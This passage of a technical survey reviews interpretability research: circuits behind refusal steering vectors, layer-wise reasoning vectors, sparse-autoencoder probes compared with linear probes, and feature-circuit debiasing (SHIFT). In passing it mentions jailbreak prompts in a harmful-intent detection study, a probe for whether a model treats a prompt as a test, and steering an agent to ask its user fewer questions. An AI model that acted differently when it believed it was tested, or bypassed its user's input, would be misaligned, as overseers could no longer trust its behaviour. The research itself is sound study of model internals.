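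The largest gap in this account is what the MLPs compute, which Cheng and colleagues did not examine. MLPs receive about half of the top edges in all three models, and blocking the steering vector's direct effect on them weakens steering about as much as blocking its direct effect on values. They also note that they studied only refusal, which is unusually easy to steer, and used one steering layer per model, chosen because the difference in means worked best there.

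### Which coordinates matter

The same gradients show which coordinates of the steering vector the later layers are sensitive to. Cheng and colleagues set the coordinates with the smallest average gradients to zero and steered with the rest. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of coordinates removed in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. This is better evidence of sparsity than the squared lengths that Siu and colleagues reported, because the test measures behaviour. But removing the coordinates smallest in magnitude worked almost as well up to about 80%, and removing random ones did little harm up to about 40%, which means that much of the signal is redundant.

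The method kept many of the same coordinates for the three kinds of vector, far more than chance would predict. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared subspace. But the gradients depend heavily on the later layers, which are the same for all three vectors, so the method would tend to keep the same coordinates even for vectors with little in common.

Making a steering vector sparser does not necessarily make it more precise. In Gemma, the full vector raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, from 12.8 to 17.6 on ordinary text. Removing 84% of the vector's coordinates raised perplexity further, to 20.1. At the highest levels of sparsity in Llama, the difference-in-means vector lost nearly all its power to induce refusals but kept much of its power to weaken them. A single circuit averaged over both directions of steering may hide such differences.

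### Reasoning vectors at different layers

Cheng and colleagues held the layer fixed and varied the vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate vector at each layer for the same goal. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to maths problems in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and kept the models' own weights fixed. Qwen's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 14% without steering and 44% after ordinary training of all the weights. Adding a vector at just one layer raised it to 35 to 40%, for most choices of layer.

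Steering vectors trained at many different layers work about equally well, but Sinii and colleagues conclude that the layers rely on different mechanisms. To test whether an early vector turns into the later ones as it passes through the network, they steered at one layer and measured the resulting shift in the residual stream at each later layer. The shift kept a fairly consistent direction from token to token, but it soon became nearly orthogonal to the vectors they had trained at the later layers.

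The evidence is strongest for the last layer, because a vector there has no further layers to act on and can only change the logits. In Qwen, it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues started the unsteered model's answer with "To", accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning at this layer therefore comes from a better first word.

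Sinii and colleagues also tested a vector from one layer earlier, which has one layer left to pass through, by adding it at selected points inside that layer. In Qwen, more than half of the gain remained when the vector skipped the attention heads, so most of the gain came through the MLP and the direct path to the logits. Adding the vector to the values of one particular head recovered the rest, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys had little effect. This vector still favoured "To", but it also favoured words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and line breaks and comment markers that often precede a calculation in code. In Llama, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

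The claim of separate mechanisms is less certain for the other layers. Steering at any layer before the last produced similar shifts at the end of the network, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between the shifts from any two layers. The vectors may take different routes to similar results, or they may soon join a common route that a comparison with the later vectors does not detect. A circuit search like the one Cheng and colleagues used could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether steering at layers 10 and 15 relies on the same edges from layer 16 onwards.

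### Choosing where to steer

Causal analysis can also come before steering. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, looked for the attention heads that produce a contrast in the unsteered model, and then steered only those. One of their contrasts is between answering "What is truth?" in prose and in verse. They recorded a head's output on the verse prompt, patched it into a run on the prose prompt, and measured

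$$\text{IE} = \log P(\text{verse reply}) - \log P(\text{prose reply})$$

with both probabilities taken from the patched model. Using the probability of the entire reply avoids having to find a single word that stands for verse. They ranked all heads by this score, or by a cheaper gradient estimate, using 50 pairs of prompts for each task. The other two tasks were inducing refusals and making feedback less flattering to a user who says they love their own poem.

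In three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering the top-ranked heads succeeded 40% of the time on average across many steering strengths and numbers of heads. Steering heads chosen by probe accuracy or at random succeeded at most 34% of the time on average. With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and task. On new kinds of prompt, success rates varied much more, from 10–30% for the feedback task to 40–80% for refusal.

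The advantage over probes suggests that the heads behind a natural contrast are often good places to steer, but the connection is loose. On the original feedback prompts, steering a random 3% of heads succeeded every time. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that steering all heads at once sometimes worked as well as steering the selected ones. Successful steering at a given place is therefore weak evidence that the model normally computes the behavior there.

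### Whether the unsteered model uses the same circuit

The same doubt applies to the circuits that Cheng and colleagues found. Those circuits carry a difference introduced by the experimenters, and the model might use other circuits to decline an ordinary request. There is some reason to expect overlap, though. A head's value matrix is the same with or without steering, so if a natural activation lies partly along $s$ and the head attends to it, the head will write the same steering value vector. The difference in means also has a realistic size, since at a strength of 1 it equals the average natural gap between the two kinds of request at the token where Cheng and colleagues measured it.

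Steering added the vector at every token, including many where the signal would not normally occur. In an unsteered run, attention has to carry information from the request to the start of the reply. Steering makes this step unnecessary because the signal is already there, which could explain why freezing the attention patterns did so little damage. The circuit also starts at the steering layer, so it can't include the earlier heads and MLPs that normally write the refusal direction, and is at best the later part of the natural mechanism.

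*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It tests function vectors, another kind of steering vector, which are meant to make a model carry out a particular task. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four other vectors of the same length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09, so the direction mattered. The researchers then kept the task but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed with the old label. The vector evidently did more to promote a particular word than to represent the correct answer.

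They also added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it soon after it was added removed the task-specific effect, so the model had not quickly turned the vector into a state that persisted without it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues more generally that steering analysis may show how to control a network without showing how the network reasons.

A more direct test for refusal would use naturally contrasting prompts, such as the matched questions that Son and colleagues wrote, where the model declines one and answers the other. A researcher could patch only the edges of the steering circuit from one unsteered run to the other and measure how much of the natural difference they recover. The comparison should be an equally large circuit for steering an unrelated concept from the same layer. Much higher recovery with the refusal circuit would be good evidence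 that the model uses it without steering. Freezing the attention patterns in the same experiment would show whether steering skips a step. If freezing them caused a much larger drop than the roughly 10% seen under steering, the unsteered model must rely on changes in attention that the steering vector makes unnecessary.

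## Dictionary features as a basis for probes and steering vectors

A probe direction and a steering vector are both lists of weights on the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder offers another set of coordinates, its dictionary features, which people can try to name. If a researcher puts the weights on these features instead, a probe becomes a short list of the named features it uses to classify, and a steering vector becomes a list of the named features it adds. For probes, researchers can easily test whether this helps by comparing classifiers, because better coordinates should give a better classifier.

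### How to build a probe on features

A researcher runs the model on labelled texts, records the activation $x$ at the last token, and uses the autoencoder to calculate the feature activations $f_i(x)$. A dictionary may have a million features, so the researcher keeps only the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between the positive training texts $P$ and the negative ones $N$. The SAE probe is a logistic regression on those $k$ activations. Researchers usually compare it with a logistic regression on $x$ itself, using texts that neither classifier was trained on.

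In Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary probe learns 3,584 weights, while an SAE probe with $k = 16$ learns 16. Having fewer weights should reduce overfitting when there is little training data. Each weight also belongs to a feature with a description, so a person can check what the probe relies on. And a probe limited to a few main concepts should be less likely to pick up incidental cues, such as punctuation, that stop working on new texts.

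The SAE probe, however, has less information because its input excludes the error $\varepsilon(x)$. If part of the concept lies there, no choice of weights can recover it. The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept, or may have split it into dozens of narrow ones. The selection step scores features one at a time, so it may pick sixteen near-duplicates.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

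*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares probes that use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. The comparison covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and public dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

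With so many dictionaries and values of $k$, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on a test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured what SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods. For each task, they picked the baseline with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection, a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows" test. Adding SAE probes can lower the test AUROC. For example, if the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86, the procedure picks the SAE probe and the test AUROC falls by 0.02.

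With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit from SAE probes under such easy conditions, so they also tested four harder ones.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
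| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered, for example translated (8 datasets) | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. Using layer 20 for all tasks may have favoured the baselines, which did best there, because a concept could have a cleaner feature at another layer.

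The covariate shift results are the most damaging, because resistance to incidental cues was a main reason to expect an advantage. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature described as "mentions of living rooms" reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. It was active on the English phrase and completely inactive on its French translation. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank the features by the relevance of their descriptions, and dropped the less relevant ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three datasets, far less than the shift had lowered it. So the probes' main problem was that features with relevant descriptions covered only part of the concept.

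### Advantages that simple baselines matched

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. It took each feature's maximum over all tokens of the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still saw only the last token. A fairer rival learns which tokens to look at, with one vector $q$ for weighting tokens and another, $v$, for reading them:

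$$\text{score} = \sum_t \text{softmax}_t(q \cdot x_t)\,(v \cdot x_t)$$

The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines included this probe. The three rates would match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, though the paper describes the comparison as covering 60. The number of wins is small with either total.

SAE probes also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. On a task that separates human from AI-written text, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 while responding mostly to full stops. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. Either probe could have revealed the flaw, but ready-made feature descriptions make it quicker to find. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) finds that features used to classify malicious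 prompts also pick up such shortcuts, so someone still has to check what the features respond to.

One feature kept its lead over logistic regression in an experiment on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels, and on those sentences a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. However, this test favours any classifier that follows the training labels less closely. Agreeing with the vote on these sentences means disagreeing with CoLA, so random guessing would get half of them right, while a classifier that reproduced CoLA's labels exactly would get none. The classifiers were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the rest.

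Across eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also mention one study in which SAE probes using all features and all tokens outperformed the baselines on safety-related data, but those baselines again used only a single token. The 113 datasets have since become a benchmark for new designs, for example in *Shaped SAEs* (2026).

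### Harmful intent and Google DeepMind's decision

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested SAE probes on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, taking the harmful ones from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's safeguards, while some harmless prompts looked harmful because they quoted a harmful request and asked how many words it had. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

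An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse on both. With five or more features, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the ordinary probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. Reconstruction error caused some of the loss, since a probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations.

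The features did help before the comparison began, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences for both kinds of probe. Part of the ordinary probe's success on unfamiliar prompts therefore came from correcting a flaw that the team had found with an SAE.

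The team decided to give SAE research lower priority, at least for the short term, and to work on other subjects, such as comparing models before and after training. Besides this result, they cited SAEs' failures at steering and at removing knowledge from models, and how few tasks anyone had found where SAEs clearly beat a good baseline. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

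In the discussion that followed, Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not give probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that could be false. He also thought probing a poor choice of task because it requires labelled data that isolates the concept, and he expects interpretability to be most valuable where no such data exists. A member of the team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggests that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts.

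Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one used to label the data. A feature could represent the model's concept exactly and still score worse than a probe fitted to the labels. The commenter suggested testing how well each predicts something the model does, such as whether it will refuse. This is reasonable because a feature the model uses should then have an advantage over one that only fits the dataset.

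Later comparisons also favour supervised probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations with known features, so the labels are not in doubt. Ordinary probes reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. In a model that predicts protein structure, *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found that the best single feature scored 0.12 to 0.32 lower in F1 than an ordinary probe. A probe on all features recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's score in the main part of the network. In this model, most of the information survives the encoding but is spread over many features, so a short, readable list of features does not capture it.

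### When neither kind of probe transfers

Ordinary probes may also be unreliable on unfamiliar data where features do poorly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. They trained on 2,000 questions about encyclopaedia passages, using a chat version of Gemma 2. On similar questions, the best single features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%.

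Results varied widely on other kinds of question. At layer 31, the probe and several features detected equations with an undefined variable, such as $n \times t$ when only $n$ and $u$ have values. Some features matched the probe on another set of passage questions but did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe failed on questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, while a few features did fairly well. Combining features improved accuracy on familiar questions but did not beat the best single feature on unfamiliar ones.

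This partly supports dictionaries, because they did contain good features for several of the other question types. But Heindrich and colleagues found those features by searching with labelled examples of the same question types. Training on passage questions alone did not select them, and someone with unfamiliar data could not have known which feature to trust.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, offer a geometric reason why probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose three concepts share a two-dimensional space, with directions 120 degrees apart:

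$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

An activation is $z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + z_3 v_3$, with strengths $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and at most two concepts present at once. We want to detect whether $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. In training, concept 2 appears with concept 1 or with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together. The direction $w = (1,\ 0.58)$ then gives a perfect probe, because

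$$w \cdot v_1 = 1, \qquad w \cdot v_2 = 0, \qquad w \cdot v_3 = -1$$

and the score is $z_1 - z_3$. In training, at least one of the two is always zero, so the unwanted $-z_3$ does no harm. If a new text has $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.8$, the score is only 0.1 and the probe misses the concept. The activation still contains the answer, since no other mixture of at most two concepts with positive strengths gives the same point. But reading it requires a search for that mixture, which no single dot product can do.

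Sparse coding performs such a search separately for each activation. Given a dictionary $W$, it looks for the strengths $h$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12 \|x - W h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

An autoencoder saves computation by training one encoder to estimate which concepts are present in a single step, but that encoder may depend on which concepts occurred together in its training data. On artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a search did not meaningfully help, because the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, the search was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts. With a dictionary learned by alternating between searching and updating the directions, it reached 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for linear probes. With thousands of concepts, this method also learned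 poor directions and was less accurate than the probes.

The gains almost vanish on real activations. Averaged over eight text-classification tasks in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 95.79% for the search with its own learned dictionary, 95.62% for linear probes and 94.63% for the autoencoder. These tests contained no new combinations, which were the reason for using sparse coding. Nobody knows how often the failure in the three-concept example occurs in language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues make a good case that the dictionary is the part to improve, but they do not yet have a better way to learn one at full scale.

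### Features that change from one training run to the next

Even when an SAE probe classifies well, the features it uses may not be a stable explanation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries several times on the same activations with different random starting values. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

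A few extremely large values in the residual stream cause this by putting most of the variance along one direction. Many autoencoders limit how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so they can rebuild this direction from many sets of features whose other components cancel out. Removing one feature disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important.

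The same direction also inflates the usual measure of quality. If it carries a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w_1}$$

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.97$). The dictionary leaves 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, which is about 13% of the variance outside that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

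The evidence suggests that this does not explain the poor record of SAE probes. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, average accuracy on four classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The Gemma models used in most of the comparisons above are also among the least affected. The correction matters more when someone uses the ranking to choose features for an intervention. Delisle and Tan swapped the activations of five features, picked from the top 50, to make a model switch between "is" and "are". Leaving out features aligned with the dominant direction raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen. The instability remains outside this top group, and roughly half of all features do not recur in a second run.

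### Splitting an existing probe into features

A researcher can also keep an accurate ordinary probe and use the dictionary only to explain it. Substituting the autoencoder's sum for $x$ splits the score of a probe direction $w$ exactly:

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot v_i) + w \cdot b + w \cdot \varepsilon(x)$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's direct contribution. The last term is the part that no feature explains, and it can be most of the score. For one published probe, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a margin of 3.84 on the original activations, of which 1.00 came from the reconstruction and 2.84 from the error. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the predictions made from the reconstruction but only 2.1% of those made from the original activations. An experiment on the reconstruction alone would have greatly overstated how much the probe relies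 on those features.

Some researchers instead look for the feature whose direction is most similar to the probe's. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used a probe that detects whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use, and found no feature in a small Gemma model with a cosine similarity to the probe above 0.20. The dictionary may still contain the concept, because an accurate probe can point far from the difference in means when it corrects for noise. A feature exactly along the difference in means would then match the probe poorly. Comparing features with the difference in means as well would help to tell whether the feature is missing.

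### Why a steering vector should not go through the encoder

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne and colleagues (2024) argue that the obvious way to explain a steering vector, feeding it to the autoencoder and seeing which features become active, gives misleading results for two reasons.

Steering vectors are unlike anything the encoder saw in training. An encoder typically computes something like

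$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $b$ is close to the average activation. A difference in means has already lost this average, because it is present in both groups and cancels. Subtracting $b$ again moves the input far from any normal activation. If the steering vector is short compared with $b$, the active features will be nearly the same as for a vector of zeros, and the list will mostly describe the encoder's constants.

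The encoder also can't output negative coefficients. Suppose a politeness vector is the mean activation on polite texts minus the mean on rude ones. If a feature for insults averages 0 on the polite texts and 2 on the rude ones, its coefficient should be −2. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the insult feature is missing from the list, even though much of the vector's effect may come from reducing insults. Mayne and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on GPT-2 XL in which some of the listed features seemed irrelevant, and removing them sometimes improved steering.

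For a difference in means, both problems go away if one encodes the texts first and subtracts afterwards. Writing bars for averages over each group,

$$d = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,P} - \bar f_i^{\,N}\right) v_i + \left(\bar\varepsilon^{\,P} - \bar\varepsilon^{\,N}\right)$$

The encoder now receives only ordinary activations, the coefficients can be negative, and $b$ cancels. The difference between the errors remains, and its size shows how much of the vector the features fail to explain. This method doesn't work for a vector trained by gradient descent, which isn't computed from two groups of texts. Other methods, such as gradient pursuit, skip the encoder and search for a sparse combination of features that fits the given vector.

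### From a probe on features to a steering vector

One can also start with features and end with a steering vector. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained a linear probe on all the features of a dictionary and used its weights to combine the feature directions:

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}^{T}\, w_{\text{probe}} = \sum_i w_i\, v_i$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream has the same effect on the reconstruction as raising every feature $i$ by $\alpha w_i$, including features the encoder would have left at zero. If the weights were the average feature differences from the previous equation, $v$ would be the ordinary difference in means without its error term, so anything new in the method comes from the regression weights. These weights correct for correlations between features, and the same kind of correction made probe directions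 worse at steering in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Yap did not compare the vectors with a plain difference in means, and lists this as a limitation.

Yap used Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as an agent that could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user. Yap built vectors for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference) and tested them on 50 tasks. The unsteered model mostly asked the user. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10, an increase of about one standard deviation. The vector had an effect when added only while the model read the prompt, but no detectable effect when added only while the model wrote its replies.

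All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user, although they were nearly at right angles to one another. Yap concludes that they act on a single axis, from deferring to acting independently, rather than on five traits. The vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference support this reasonably well, since each increased the number of other tool calls by 0.62 to 1.00 standard deviations at the same strength. Each also led to a different mix of actions. For example, the autonomy vector led the model to run code, while the tool-use vector, at a higher strength, led it to make almost only web searches.

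The other two vectors are much weaker evidence. Yap's autonomy measure counts any run without a question to the user as autonomous, even if the model makes no tool calls. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had the largest effects on this measure, 1.29 standard deviations, but they mainly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. By Yap's measures, adding the deference vector also made the model less deferential, and adding the persistence vector made it less persistent. All 35 steered conditions used trait vectors. None used a random vector of equal length, which would show how much any large disturbance reduces the model's questions.

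Risk calibration is also Yap's example of a direction that predicts a behaviour without producing it, like the correctness signal in the Countdown model. Its probe used the same dictionary and layer as the tool-use probe and fitted its labels equally well ($R^2$ of 0.795 and 0.792). Yap says the risk vector's effect on the number of other tool calls is zero at best, but elsewhere reports an effect of 0.26 standard deviations on the same count at strength 2, compared with 0.62 for the tool-use vector. The contrast between the two vectors is therefore less sharp than Yap suggests.

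## Tracing a behaviour to dictionary features and editing them

Probes and steering vectors require someone to choose a concept first. Researchers can instead start from a model's behaviour and look for the dictionary features that contribute to it. They choose a number that measures the behaviour, estimate each feature's effect on it, and name the most influential features by reading texts that activate them. They then suppress or amplify the named features and check whether the behaviour changes as they would expect from the names.

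When the texts come in matched pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", attribution patching supplies the estimates. Without pairs, Marks and colleagues estimate what would happen if a feature were absent. Setting the activation $f_i$ to zero changes the measure $m$ by roughly

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(0 - f_i) = -f_i\,(\nabla_x m \cdot v_i)$$

The second form follows because raising $f_i$ by one adds the feature's direction $v_i$ to the activation $x$. Suppose $m$ is a classifier's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the gradient along its direction is −0.3, removing the feature raises the loss by about 0.6. An increase of that size would lower the probability of the correct label from 90% to 49%.

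A study of this kind can succeed by finding an unexpected feature, by changing the behaviour, or by explaining how the feature leads to the behaviour. Success at one does not imply success at the others. For example, a vector can make a model write like a villain even if the model was not using that vector before.

### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024. These circuits explain a path from input to output better than most later work does, but only for simple grammar in a very small model, Pythia-70M. In "The athlete that the managers like …", the verb has to agree with "athlete". Some early features detect that the subject is singular, and later ones promote singular verbs. A second route also starts with the features that detect a singular subject, but features that detect the relative clause help carry this information to the end of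 the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars …" shares over 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit.

Averaged across four kinds of sentence, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The comparison favours the features because their circuits also include error nodes, and each error node is an entire vector while a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without the error nodes, and found that removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit they labelled by hand also had low faithfulness, so the explanation is clear but covers a small part of the behaviour.

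Marks and colleagues then automated the search by grouping texts on which the model's internal state was similar and building a circuit for each group, which gave thousands of circuits. In one group, the model continued numbered lists. The circuit unexpectedly combined general features for "the next number" with narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A", although the task looked like a single skill. They leave open the problem of checking how accurate thousands of such circuits are.

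### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) uses a feature circuit to repair a classifier. Marks and colleagues tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do well on gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

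The circuit for this classifier contained 67 features. Effect sizes can't show which of them to remove, because gender predicts the label as well as profession does on the training data, so a person has to read the examples. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant to the task, including one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that was active on "RN" and "nurse". They then set the 55 features to zero and optionally retrained the probe on the same biased data.

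The table shows accuracy on the test set. Gender accuracy is the share of the classifier's answers that match the person's gender, counting an answer of "professor" as male, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
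| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

From the first two columns we can work out who gained. Let $a$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The answer matches gender when it is right for the first pair of groups or wrong for the second, so

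$$\text{profession} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

For the original classifier, this gives $a = 99.3\%$ and $b = 24.5\%$. After SHIFT, the values are 92.5% and 84.5%. Removing the features lowered accuracy by about 7 points on people who fit the pattern in the training data and raised it by 60 points on people who didn't.

This is a large change in behaviour, but a simpler method, the concept bottleneck, recovered about 80% of what SHIFT gained before retraining. It needs no feature dictionary and gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography and each of 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Editing neurons instead was unworkable because almost none of the important ones had a recognisable meaning.

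Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove an unwanted cue without knowing in advance what it is. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because the people who judged the features had designed the task and knew the cue was gender. A better test would give the 67 features to someone who had not seen the training set and had been told only to build a profession classifier.

### How much of the repair needed a dictionary

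A later re-test, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that most of the repair came from features that act on single words. Ten of the 55 features come from the dictionary for the embedding, which represents the words before the model has done any computation on the sentence. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, while removing the other 45 instead gave 84% and 58.5%.

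Another method uses no dictionary and instead deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training texts. A probe trained this way on layer 1 reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was only 86.5%, so deletion matches SHIFT only if the layer can be chosen freely.

Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, but listing the words that best separate the two training groups would probably have revealed "he" and "she" immediately. The re-test concludes that the dataset is too easy, not that SHIFT is a bad method. It proposes harder targets for which no list of words would be enough, such as a probe for deception or a reward model that scores flattery as if it were correctness.

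Other researchers turned the procedure into a score for comparing dictionaries. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model or a second probe trained to detect gender. The score is the accuracy the biased classifier gains when the features are removed, divided by the accuracy it would gain from training on balanced data. The original experiment would score 0.86 before retraining and 1.00 after. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, adopted the score but dropped the language-model judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. Selecting features with a gender probe makes the test repeatable, but it requires gender labels, which SHIFT was supposed to do without.

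The effect of automation is hard to separate from the effect of the choice of features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used dictionaries specialised for rare concepts and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. After retraining, the gap between specialised and general dictionaries shrank to half a percentage point. The figures for the general dictionary are identical to those in the original experiment, where people chose the features by hand. Labelled data helped select the specialised dictionary's features, so some of the gain may come from the labels. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, CircuitLasso, needs fewer features than SHIFT on the same task and takes much less time, especially in large models.

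In a larger model, no single way of ranking features was best. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed features from Gemma-2-9B to weaken demographic stereotypes. Removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output weakened race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggests. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

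### Persona features in GPT-4o

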